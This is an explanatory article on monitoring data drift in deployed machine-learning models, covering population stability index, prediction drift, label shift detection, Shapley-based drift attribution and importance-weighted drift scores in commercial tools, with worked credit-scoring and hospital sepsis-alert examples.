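# Measuring data drift by the features a model relies on

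## Why would a drift monitor ask what the model uses?

Data drift is a difference between the data used to build or last check a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Companies monitor drift largely because they cannot tell, when a model makes its predictions, whether those predictions are right. In credit scoring, for example, a bank's scorecard, usually a logistic regression, turns facts such as income, age and recent credit enquiries into a probability that an applicant will default. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers whose average predicted probability of default over the next 12 months is 5%. If the scorecard is accurate, about five of them will default, and the bank can count them when the year is over. Until then, it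 has the applications and the scores but no outcomes to check them against.

Engineers call the missing outcomes labels. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), labels take several days to arrive for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical predictions. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated the effect of this delay. Their classifier predicted whether people working in the technology industry seek treatment for a mental illness, and they let it deteriorate over about five weeks of simulated traffic. They set an alarm for a fall of more than five points in precision, the share of positive predictions that turn out right. The alarm went off after about ten days when labels arrived immediately, but did not go off during the simulation when they arrived a month late.

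So people who run models instead compare the inputs and predictions in a recent sample of live data with those in a reference sample, usually taken from the training data or an earlier period of production. They nearly always find differences, but it is hard to tell which ones matter.

### When is a change harmful?

A harmful shift is a change in the data that worsens the deployed model's performance, whether or not anyone has the labels to see it yet. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes this as an excessive rise in the model's expected loss. Older terms classify changes by where they occur. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X changes, but the probability of the outcome Y given X does not. For example, a bank might get more young applicants, who repay just as young applicants did before. In concept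 shift, the probability of Y given X changes, so the same sort of applicant might now default more often. The evidence shows that covariate shift can harm performance and that concept shift can leave it unharmed.

A shift in the inputs can raise a model's accuracy or lower it, by a little or a lot. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how known input shifts in 14 datasets affected a pretrained classifier for tables. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on hospital readmission of diabetes patients, fell by 2.8 points on credit default, a drop they count as benign, and fell by 83.5 points on a forest-cover dataset. Drift detectors did not distinguish these cases. Six of the 15 existing detectors in the comparison raised an alarm on practically every batch of the diabetes data, even though the model had become more accurate there. The detector that Nguyen and colleagues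 designed to react to harm did hardly better on that data, staying silent on at most 8% of batches.

Under pure covariate shift, the model's error rate is the probability that a live case falls in the region where the model is wrong. The inputs can therefore change a great deal without changing the error rate, as long as the data only move within the region where the model is right.

Concept shift can do damage without changing the distributions of the inputs. Lafrance and colleagues generated data from a causal model fitted to a survey and gradually weakened the link between how much a person's condition interferes with work and whether that person seeks treatment. The classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below their floor of 0.70, while these distributions stayed the same by construction. But the classifier tolerated other concept shifts. When they weakened the links to treatment from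 family history, employers' benefits and care options in turn, each by as much as half, precision never settled below the floor.

The harm from drift also depends on what one measures. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that a credit model can keep ranking applicants in nearly the right order while the probability of default given their features changes. A bank that only accepts the top half of applicants would lose little from this, but one that sets interest rates by the predicted probability would misprice its loans.

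A fault in the data pipeline can also look like either kind of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A join between two tables fails, and the pipeline fills in zero activity for users who are listening as usual. Recorded activity drops, which looks like a change in the audience. Users with zero recorded activity also leave less often than such users did before, which looks like concept shift, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

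### Scoring the drift of one feature

The measures in everyday use ignore all this and ask only how far one feature's distribution has moved. The commonest in finance is the population stability index, or PSI. One sorts the feature's values into bins, works out each bin's share of the reference data and of the live data, and computes

PSI = sum over bins of (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share).

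Take a feature with two bins, whether a customer applied online or at a branch. In the reference data the split is 50/50, and in the live data 75% apply online. Then

PSI = (0.75 − 0.50) × ln(0.75/0.50) + (0.25 − 0.50) × ln(0.25/0.50) = 0.101 + 0.173 ≈ 0.27.

Du Pisanie and colleagues report the rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small one, and anything higher means a substantial one. Many teams use a single threshold of 0.2. These cut-offs don't adjust for the sample size or the number of bins, both of which affect how large a PSI can arise by chance. PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample and occupied in the other. *Data Drift*, a documentation page from the monitoring software vendor Fiddler, describes one fix, adding one to every bin's count.

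Jensen-Shannon distance is always finite. It compares each of the two distributions with their average using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another, then takes the square root of the mean of the two results. Some authors omit the square root and report the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions (the shares of data at or below each value) and calculates how often chance would produce a gap that size if nothing had changed. In large samples, it detects almost any change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of an attribute that splits 50/50 among 100,000 customers and 50.5/49.5 among the next 100,000. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though few practitioners would care about the change. The name is also used differently in Amazon's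 monitoring service, where the distance that goes with this test is the largest gap between two histogram bars, not between cumulative shares (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*).

Du Pisanie and colleagues remark at the end of their review that none of the measures they considered shows how a change in the data affects the model's output. Measuring that effect requires looking at the model.

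### Scoring how much the model depends on a feature

A scorecard with two yes-or-no features is enough to show the main tools. Let the predicted probability of default, in percent, be

f = 2.9 + 4 × card + 0.2 × online,

where card is 1 for an applicant who holds a credit card with another provider and online is 1 for an applicant who applied online. In the reference data half the applicants have a 1 on each feature, so the average prediction is 2.9 + 2 + 0.1 = 5%.

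Permutation importance gives one number per feature for the whole dataset. It is calculated by shuffling the feature's column among the rows, leaving the other columns alone, and measuring how much worse the model predicts or, without labels, how far its predictions move. Shuffling the card column changes the entry in about half the rows and moves the prediction by 4 points in each of them, for an average of 2 points across all rows. Shuffling the online column moves predictions by 0.1 points on average. For linear models in general, permutation importance follows the size of the coefficient once the features are on a common scale, a result that *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) credits to Hooker and colleagues.

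An attribution is a different quantity, the share of a single prediction that belongs to one feature. The usual way to compute it comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it through a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work: each employee's Shapley value is the extra profit from that employee's arrival, averaged over all the groups that might already be there. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several existing explanation methods under this scheme and named the result SHAP. The features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the average prediction when one fixes the features in S at the applicant's own values and draws the rest from the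 reference data. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ].

The factorials amount to averaging over every order in which one could fix the features one at a time.

The model predicts 7.1% for an applicant who has a card elsewhere and applied online, compared with an average prediction of 5%. Fixing the card feature first raises the expected prediction from 5% to 7.0%, and then fixing the online feature raises it to 7.1%. In the other order, it rises from 5% to 5.1% and then to 7.1%. Card receives 2 percentage points and online 0.1 in both cases. The order makes no difference in a linear model, and the attribution reduces to the weight times the distance of the feature's value from its mean, as Lundberg and Lee note.

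Monitoring methods rely on two properties of these values. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) describes both. First, the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, here 2 + 0.1 = 7.1 − 5. Second, a feature that never changes the expected prediction, whichever features it is added to, gets exactly zero. If the weight on online were zero, every applicant's attribution for it would be zero, however many people switched to applying online. This is true of Shapley values as defined above, but Chen and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model does not use if it correlates with one the model does use. Averaging the absolute values of a feature's attributions over the reference data gives a measure of its importance, which is 2 for card and 0.1 for online,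 the same as with shuffling.

### Hundreds of features

If the share of online applicants rises from 50% to 75%, the PSI is 0.27, as above, and by most rules of thumb the bank should investigate. Yet the average predicted default rate rises only from 5% to 5.05%. If the share of applicants with a card elsewhere rises from 50% to 75%, the PSI is again 0.27, so a monitor that uses only the PSI raises the same alarm. But this time the average prediction rises from 5% to 6%, which is one more expected default among the bank's 100 customers.

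With two features, somebody can look into every alarm. With 200 features and a test that errs 5% of the time, a monitor will raise about ten false alarms per check on average, even if nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran monitors for 30 simulated days on census data with 14 features, drawing each day's batch from the reference distribution so that there was no drift. At 50 rows a day, PSI passed 0.2 on all 30 days. At 200 rows it did so on 1.6 days on average, and at 300 rows or more it never did. More data prevents the false alarms caused by small samples, but not the alarms caused by real drift in features that hardly matter. As the Kolmogorov-Smirnov example shows, a significance test will find more of that drift as the samples grow.

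*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes models at Meta with tens of thousands of features, where engineering bugs have almost always corrupted some of them. When an unimportant feature breaks, accuracy usually stays the same. Meta's earlier system alerted the on-call engineer whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%. It produced so many false alerts that engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. Interviews in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) suggest that this is common, since the most frequent complaint was about alerts that fire while the model is performing adequately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that software now does most of the detecting, while people still do much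 of the work of configuring monitors and investigating their output. It also found little evidence on what works. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live production.

Knowing which features a model uses lets a drift monitor give low priority to drift in features that barely affect the output. Shankar and colleagues did not think that weighting alerts by importance would work at Meta, because deep networks often lack clear importance scores and frequent retraining keeps changing the scores that exist. The approach has limits elsewhere too. In the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, the largest Jensen-Shannon score among 22 features exceeded the alert threshold of 0.1 at 14 of 21 steps, through sampling noise alone. The score of the most important feature never exceeded 0.013, so monitoring only that feature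 would have avoided the false alarms. It would also have missed the fall in precision, because the shift was not in the inputs.

Drift measures can account for the model's dependence on its data in several ways. The simplest, prediction drift, compares the distribution of predictions between reference and live data. Importance-weighted drift scores each feature separately, then multiplies or filters the scores by feature importances fixed on the reference data. Other methods recompute the attributions on live data and compare either a summary, such as their average size or ranking (attribution drift), or their full distribution (explanation shift). For images and text, where a single pixel or word position means little, methods compare the data within a model-relevant subspace, made up of the directions in the input or in the network's internal representation along which a change alters the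 output. All of these measures play down changes that the model does not respond to, including changes in an unused informative feature, which helps to predict the outcome but is ignored by the model.

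## What can a change in the predictions show, and what can it hide?

Measuring prediction drift is the simplest way to take the model into account. One freezes the model, runs it on both samples and compares the two sets of predictions with PSI, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test or any other measure that works for a single feature. The reference sample should leave out the cases used in training, because models are often more confident about those, and the difference in confidence would look like drift. The model is the same both times, so a real difference in the predictions must come from a difference in the inputs.

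The alarm level can be a rule of thumb, such as a PSI of 0.2, or come from simulation, which du Pisanie and colleagues describe for stability measures in general. The simulation draws many samples from the reference distribution, each the same size as the live sample, and computes the measure for each one. The alarm level is the value that only 5% of these results exceed.

A bank that monitors its model's predictions makes one comparison instead of one for each of 200 features, and a feature counts only as far as it moves the score. The comparison can also detect changes that checking each feature separately would miss. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives a small example with the model f = xz + y + z. In the reference data, the three rows (x, y, z) are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3), and the predictions are 3, 8 and 15. In the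 live data, the rows are (3, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1). Each feature still takes the values 1, 2 and 3 once, but the predictions are now 9, 8 and 6 because the values are combined differently.

### Score stability in credit

Banks tracked changes in predictions long before the term "model monitoring" was common. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, divides monitoring reports into two groups. Back-end reports track how many borrowers fall behind on payments. Front-end reports compare applicants with those the bank expected, and one of them, population stability analysis, compares the actual distribution of scores with the expected one. The bulletin treats front-end reports as an early warning because the creditworthiness of accepted applicants may take 18 to 24 months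 to become apparent. It says that banks with a large volume of loans should report at least quarterly.

The usual measure of change in the predictions is the PSI of the score. Ketchbrook Analytics' *Ongoing Monitoring*, a guide to scorecard software, gives the example of comparing the share of loans that scored between 200 and 210 when the bank developed the model with the share that score in that range now. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that banks often sort predicted default probabilities into groups of similar size, and can test the stability of these groups as they would for any attribute. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter dated March 2007 in the US deposit insurer's examination manual for credit cards, lists the index among the tests that examiners should expect to encounter. The chapter says the index helps measure erosion in a model's predictive power, but this overstates what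 the index can do, because its calculation doesn't include outcomes. The current US guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, calls for ongoing monitoring but names no index.

The PSI of a score depends heavily on the bins. Take the scorecard from the previous section, f = 2.9 + 4 × card + 0.2 × online, and let the two features be independent. A quarter of the reference applicants then score 2.9%, a quarter 3.1%, a quarter 6.9% and a quarter 7.1%. Suppose the bank uses two bins, below and above 5%. If the share of online applicants rises from 50% to 75%, the share of applicants in each bin stays the same and the PSI is zero. If the share with a card elsewhere rises by the same amount, the PSI is 0.27. Although the two features have drifted equally, the bank gets an alarm only for the change in card holding, which raises its expected defaults,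 while the change in online applications hardly affects them.

With four bins, one for each score, both changes give a PSI of 0.27. PSI depends on how many applicants change bins, not how far their scores move, so a move from 2.9% to 3.1% counts as much as one from 2.9% to 6.9%. The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the move into account. For two samples of equal size, it is the average absolute difference between predictions after both sets are sorted and paired in order. It is 0.05 percentage points for the online drift and 1 point for the card drift.

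### When only the mix of classes changes

Prediction drift has a firm theoretical basis for one kind of shift, called label shift. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease. The model flags about that share for several months, then flags 5% in January. They assume label shift, which means that the share of patients with pneumonia may have changed, but X-rays of patients with pneumonia look as they did before, and so do X-rays of patients without it.

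Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. Under label shift these two rates stay fixed, because they depend only on what the X-rays look like within each group. If a share s of the patients has the disease, then

share flagged = 0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8 × s.

When the share of patients who are sick rises from 10% to 20%, the share flagged rises from 18% to 26%. We can also calculate in reverse, from 26% flagged to 20% sick. This would fail for a classifier that flagged half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones, because it would flag half of all patients however many were sick.

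For more than two classes, the rates form a table called a confusion matrix, with a column for each true class and a row for each predicted class. Multiplying this matrix by the shares of the true classes gives the shares of the predicted classes. If the matrix is invertible, only one mix of true classes fits a given mix of predictions. The distribution of predictions then changes if and only if the distribution of classes does, provided that every class in the live data also occurred in training. The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, and it needs only the classifier's outputs, so Lipton and colleagues call it black-box shift detection. On images of handwritten digits, their test detected label shift more often than tests on the raw images and almost as often as a test that used the true labels.

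The argument depends on the assumption about the X-rays, which the predictions cannot confirm. If a new illness or a new scanner changes what the images look like, the share flagged may rise or fall while the share with pneumonia stays the same. Even if the assumption holds, an alarm shows only that the mix of patients has changed. It doesn't show that the model has become worse, though the model might still need correcting. Lipton and colleagues point out that a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate it in doubtful cases, so the true share in January is probably above 5%. If so, the predictions have shifted in the right direction but by too little.

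### Testing it on other shifts

Real shifts rarely change only the mix of classes, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested the idea on shifts that break that assumption. They used small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They altered the live sample by adding random noise, rotating, moving and enlarging images, making small changes designed to fool the classifier, and removing images of one class. They varied the strength of the shift, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or all) and the size of the live sample (from 10 to 10,000 images).

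They then compared ways of reducing an image to a few numbers before testing for drift. One used the classifier's softmax outputs, the probabilities it assigns to the ten classes. They ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the ten and raised an alarm if the smallest p-value was below 0.05 divided by ten, to correct for running ten tests. Others used the most probable class alone, the raw pixels, or the output of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images (here with random, untrained weights). Another trained a separate classifier to tell reference images from live ones. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each method detected.

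| What the test compares | 100 live images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Reference-or-live classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Most probable class only | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The class probabilities did best at all three sizes, so a team with a classifier already has a fairly good drift detector. But a team that keeps only the predicted classes loses much of this advantage. With 1,000 images, the predicted classes revealed fewer than half of the shifts, and the raw pixels did better.

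The average also hides large differences between shifts. With 10,000 images, the test on class probabilities detected strong noise in every run but weak noise in only 10% of runs. Removing images of one class is a pure label shift, which the 2018 theorem covers, yet the test detected it in 40% of runs with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. The theorem is about whole distributions. In a finite sample, removing a tenth of one class out of ten changes that class's share by about one percentage point, which is easily mistaken for sampling variation.

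Some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected did no harm. In one experiment, they used photographs of objects on a turntable (COIL-100), with views from one half of the circle as the reference data and views from the other half as live data. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier was no less accurate. They also found harmless drift between the standard training and test sets of the handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To find out which shifts do damage, they suggest labelling the live images that look least like the reference data and checking the model on those. This still requires labels, but in their experiments it worked with a hundredth to a thousandth as many as a full check would need.

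### When the predictions are right to move

If a hospital's patients become sicker, a good risk model should give higher scores. The drift alarm then goes off because the model is working correctly. This may have happened at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic with the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts in four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

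| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were absent. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 and all the absent patients had been ones without alerts, the share among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been 14%. The rest of the rise must come from the 43% increase in the daily number of alerts. By the fifth week after the first case, the share had reached 23%.

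The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. COVID-19 made many patients severely ill, which would be expected to produce more high scores, but the model may also have confused the new disease with sepsis. The number of alerts is consistent with both explanations. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them, and Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. A large number of alerts can also occur without drift. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a high alert burden for the second version of the same system, although in four health systems the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 82% to 92% of the time.

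The standard credit-scoring thresholds would have done poorly here. With two bins, patients with and without an alert, the rise from 9% to 21% gives a PSI of about 0.10, the bottom of the range that counts as a small change. The PSI is about 0.14 in the fifth week, so a monitor with the common threshold of 0.2 would never have raised an alarm. A PSI of the scores, with more bins, might have been higher, but a hospital that cares about the workload would do better to set a limit on the number of alerts.

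The same thing happens in bank marketing. The OCC bulletin describes campaigns that offer credit to people within a range of scores. People with weaker scores often accept more readily than the bank expected, and people with stronger scores less readily. Losses then exceed the forecast, although borrowers at each score repay almost exactly as the model predicted. The drift in the scores is a useful warning, but retraining the model would not help. Prediction drift can matter even when nothing has gone wrong. Shanbhag and colleagues mention a lender that reaches its quarterly loan target within a month because more applicants qualify than it planned for.

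### When the predictions stay the same

Two changes in the inputs can cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn about this in credit scoring, where drift in one attribute may lower applicants' predicted risk while drift in another raises it. An analyst who looks only at the average predicted risk would conclude that the population is stable.

The whole distribution of predictions can also stay the same when the inputs change. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the model f = x₁ + x₂. In the reference data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the live data, the two ranges are swapped. Neither feature takes any of its old values, so an input monitor would report the largest possible Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for both. Yet if the features are independent, their sum has the same triangular distribution in both datasets,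 from 1 to 3 with a peak at 2. Mougan and colleagues describe it as uniform between 0 and 3, a slip that does not affect their point. The attributions do change, which is why they propose monitoring those instead.

The swap does not make the model worse if the outcome still equals x₁ + x₂ on average. But suppose the effect of x₁ levels off at 1, so that the true relation is min(x₁, 1) + x₂. In the reference data x₁ never exceeds 1, so the two formulas agree and cannot be distinguished with any amount of such data. In the live data the model's predictions are too high by x₁ − 1, which averages 0.5, while the average prediction is 2. The model has become substantially worse, but the distribution of its predictions has not changed.

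Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct cases where the inputs change but the predictions don't, because many inputs lead to the same output, but they speculate that such cases are extremely rare unless somebody is attacking the system. This is plausible for a perfect cancellation like the swap, which requires a coincidence. It is less convincing for averages, since two effects of opposite sign and similar size are enough to keep an average nearly unchanged. Drift in a feature the model ignores also leaves the predictions unchanged, and this requires no coincidence.

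Concept shift also doesn't change the scores if the inputs stay the same. The OCC bulletin describes a scorecard on which applicants scoring 200 used to include 60 good accounts for every bad one and now include only 30. The share of bad accounts at that score has roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%, but the distribution of scores could be identical in both periods. The bank would find out only from its back-end reports, after the loans had had time to fail.

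### Dividing the drift among its causes

The score combines all the features, so an alarm doesn't show which ones made the predictions drift. Shanbhag and colleagues, who worked at the monitoring vendor Fiddler, use Shapley values to divide the distance between two sets of predictions among the features. The previous section used Shapley values to divide up a single prediction in the same way.

The method takes equally large samples of reference and live data and pairs up their rows, for instance by sorting each sample by its predictions. To measure the drift due to a set of features, it replaces their values in each reference row with those from the paired live row, runs the model again and measures how far the predictions have moved. A feature's share is the drift it adds when it joins the set, averaged over every order in which the features could join. The shares add up to the total drift,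 which is not guaranteed when one multiplies each feature's drift by its importance. One can also group the rows, for example by day, and compute each feature's share for each group.

The result depends on the distance used. Shanbhag and colleagues show this with the model x + y − z, whose inputs change from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 2, 3). The prediction is 0 both times. If the distance is the difference in average predictions, the shares are 1, 2 and −3. With the Wasserstein distance they are all zero, because that distance has no sign, and a feature that undoes another's effect appears to reduce the drift. In the swap example, the difference in averages gives x₁ a share of +1 and x₂ a share of −1. A team could therefore discover changes that offset each other by computing these shares at every check, not only after an alarm. But the difference in averages does not detect changes in spread. If predictions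 that were all 1 become half 0 and half 2, the difference in averages is 0, while the Wasserstein distance is 1.

The researchers tested the method on a single artificial case. A formula predicts salaries from location, education, type of engineer and years of experience, for 2,000 people on each of three days. On the second day, a bug changes "Springfield" to "springfield", and the model treats everybody as living in the other town. The method measured a drift of $7,022.46 and assigned most of it to location on the second day. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the drifted data from the rest and took its most important feature as the cause. This also found the bug, until they added a drift in total experience, which adds only $100 a year to the predicted salary. The classifier's most important feature was then experience, because it had learned to detect changes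 in the data regardless of their effect on the predictions. The case clearly shows how the two approaches differ, but it doesn't show how well the method works on a real model or with correlated features, where mixing old and new values can produce people who could not exist.

*SHAPSHIFT*, a J.P. Morgan paper by Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), instead divides the drift among groups of people. It uses the structure of a decision tree, a model that sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the same prediction to every case that ends in the same place, or leaf. The average prediction depends only on the share of "yes" answers at each question, among the cases that reach it. The method assigns the drift to changes in these shares.

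Suppose a tree first asks whether an applicant has a card elsewhere. If not, it predicts a 3% risk of default. If so, it asks whether the applicant has made more than two recent credit enquiries, and predicts 15% if yes and 5% if no. In the reference data half the applicants have a card, and 20% of those have made many enquiries. In the live data the shares are 60% and 40%. The average prediction is

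- 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15) = 5.0% with both old shares,
- 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15) = 5.4% with only the card share updated,
- 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15) = 6.0% with only the enquiry share updated,
- 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15) = 6.6% with both updated.

Updating the card share adds 0.4 points if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, for an average of 0.5. Updating the enquiry share adds 1.0 or 1.2, for an average of 1.1. The averages add up to the whole rise of 1.6 points. About two-thirds of the rise therefore comes from more enquiries among people who already have a card, which is a more specific finding than a share for each feature would be.

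The calculation works because one can change either share without changing the other. It would not work with the share of all applicants who end up in each leaf. Those shares must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others, and there is no natural rule for choosing which to lower.

Few banks would use a single small tree. For a forest, Bewley and colleagues analyse one tree at a time. The forest's average prediction within a leaf of that tree can also change between the two samples, because the other trees split the data differently. They report this part of the change as unexplained, and keep the tree that leaves the least unexplained. For a neural network, they grow a new tree to imitate it, choosing questions so that the network's average prediction within each leaf changes as little as possible between the samples. With a ten-leaf tree on a diabetes dataset, this left 8.1% of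 the change unexplained, compared with 73% for a tree grown in the usual way.

They tested the method on 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, using models that predicted outcomes such as income, employment and commuting time. With only seven shares to explain each shift, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. They also reweighted the data to change one share at a time and checked whether the average prediction changed as the method implied. The median correlation was above 0.99, against 0.88 and 0.76 for two methods adapted from earlier work. This comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tested the other two by moving data points rather than reweighting them.

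A small unexplained part also does not mean that the explanation is the only one, because another tree might account for nearly as much of the drift with different questions. In a forest of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31.2% depending on the tree. Larger forests tended to do better because they offered more trees to choose from. One good explanation may be enough to help an engineer find a broken data feed, but a bank that wants to tell its managers why approvals have fallen should check whether the next-best trees give the same reason.

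## How is a feature's drift weighted by its importance?

Shapley values can divide prediction drift among the features, but computing them requires running the model many times on mixtures of old and new data. Credit scoring has an older and much simpler method, called characteristic analysis, which works because a traditional scorecard is a table of points. The bank divides the values of each feature, or characteristic, into bins and gives every applicant in a bin the same number of points. An applicant's score is the total of these points, and a higher score means a lower risk.

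To find out how drift in one characteristic has changed the average score, the bank computes

change in average score = sum over bins of (live share − reference share) × points for the bin.

Take a characteristic with three bins worth 10, 20 and 40 points. If the bins held 30%, 40% and 30% of applicants in the reference data and hold 20%, 40% and 40% now, the change is

(0.20 − 0.30) × 10 + (0.40 − 0.40) × 20 + (0.40 − 0.30) × 40 = −1 + 0 + 4 = +3 points.

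The PSI is 0.07, which means no substantial change by the usual rule of thumb. If a tenth of the applicants had moved from the top bin to the bottom one, the PSI would also be 0.07, but the average score would have fallen by 3 points.

Siddiqi (2006), in *Credit Risk Scorecards*, applies the same formula to age. The share of applicants under 30 rises from 31% to 46%, and the average score falls by 2.63 points. The OCC (2006), in slides for a workshop on validating credit models, carried the calculation through to defaults. Its example concerns the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments. Borrowers who spent less than 5% made up a quarter of the reference data but only 7% of current accounts, and the average score fell by 8.03 points. If 20 points double the odds of repayment, and the bank starts with 20 good accounts for every bad one, the share of bad accounts rises from just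 under 5% to 6.2%. (The slides give almost 6.4%.)

In this example the PSI is 0.72. Accounts with no recorded value contribute 0.16 of that, because their share rose from 0.04% to 3.6%, and the PSI increases sharply when a nearly empty bin gains accounts. But these accounts receive 65 points, close to the reference average of 68, so they hardly affect the score.

Only the sum over all the bins is meaningful. In an example from Ketchbrook Analytics, poultry farms rise from 10.3% to 22.5% of loan applicants. Each receives 97 points, so the increase contributes +11.8 points. The total for the industry characteristic is only +3, because the poultry farms replace other applicants who would also have received points.

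The results for all characteristics add up to the exact change in the average score, even if the characteristics are correlated. But applicants can shift between bins without changing the average. If the shares in the three-bin example went from 30/40/30 to 10/70/20, the change would be −2 + 6 − 4 = 0 points, even though the PSI would be 0.43. If only applicants in the top bin qualified for a loan, approvals would fall by a third.

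The score can also change without a change in risk. Siddiqi gives the example of credit utilisation, the share of a borrower's credit limit in use. When competing banks raise their limits, utilisation falls and scores improve, although customers may owe as much as before. Siddiqi therefore recommends tracking balances and limits separately, and comparing characteristics that ought to move together. For example, if applicants are getting younger but their time in their jobs is getting longer, the data may contain an error.

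### From points to importance

Most machine-learning models have no table of points, and their response to one feature may depend on all the others. Monitoring tools therefore combine each feature's importance with an ordinary drift score.

Fiddler multiplies a feature's drift score by its importance and calls the result prediction drift impact. Users choose PSI or Jensen-Shannon distance as the drift score. The company describes this number as a heuristic, where a higher value means the feature is likely to have contributed more to the prediction drift. According to an earlier version of its documentation, Fiddler calculated the importance itself by random ablation, which means altering a feature's values at random and averaging the absolute change in the prediction. In the current version, users have to upload their own importances. Until they do, the tool shows a dash and they get only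 the unweighted drift scores.

Arize's *What Is Prediction Drift Impact?* defines prediction drift impact as a feature's importance times its population stability index (PSI). The importance can be the average absolute SHAP value, the size of a linear coefficient, or the gain in a tree model, which measures how much splitting on the feature improved the fit. Arize recommends starting from a change in the predictions, then ranking features by prediction drift impact to decide which to look at first. It warns that a high rank doesn't prove that the feature caused the change.

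DataRobot, another monitoring vendor, reports drift and importance separately. It plots each feature's PSI against its importance, scaled so that the most important feature is at 1. A threshold on each axis divides the plot into four quadrants. The default PSI threshold is 0.15. Above the PSI threshold, important features appear in red, for immediate investigation, and less important ones in yellow, for close monitoring. Features below it are green whatever their importance. According to DataRobot's *Set up data drift monitoring*, the model counts as "Failing" if at least one important feature exceeds the PSI threshold, and as "At Risk" if only less important ones do.

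Oracle's *View Model Monitor Results* describes a similar chart, with impact on the predictions on the horizontal axis and "drift importance" on the vertical one. In Oracle's *Data Monitoring*, a feature's importance is how much it has contributed to the drift of the dataset, so a feature can have high drift importance even if the model hardly uses it. Oracle measures the dataset's drift on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how well a model can tell the old data from the new. Users see the chart only if they switch on both data monitoring and model monitoring.

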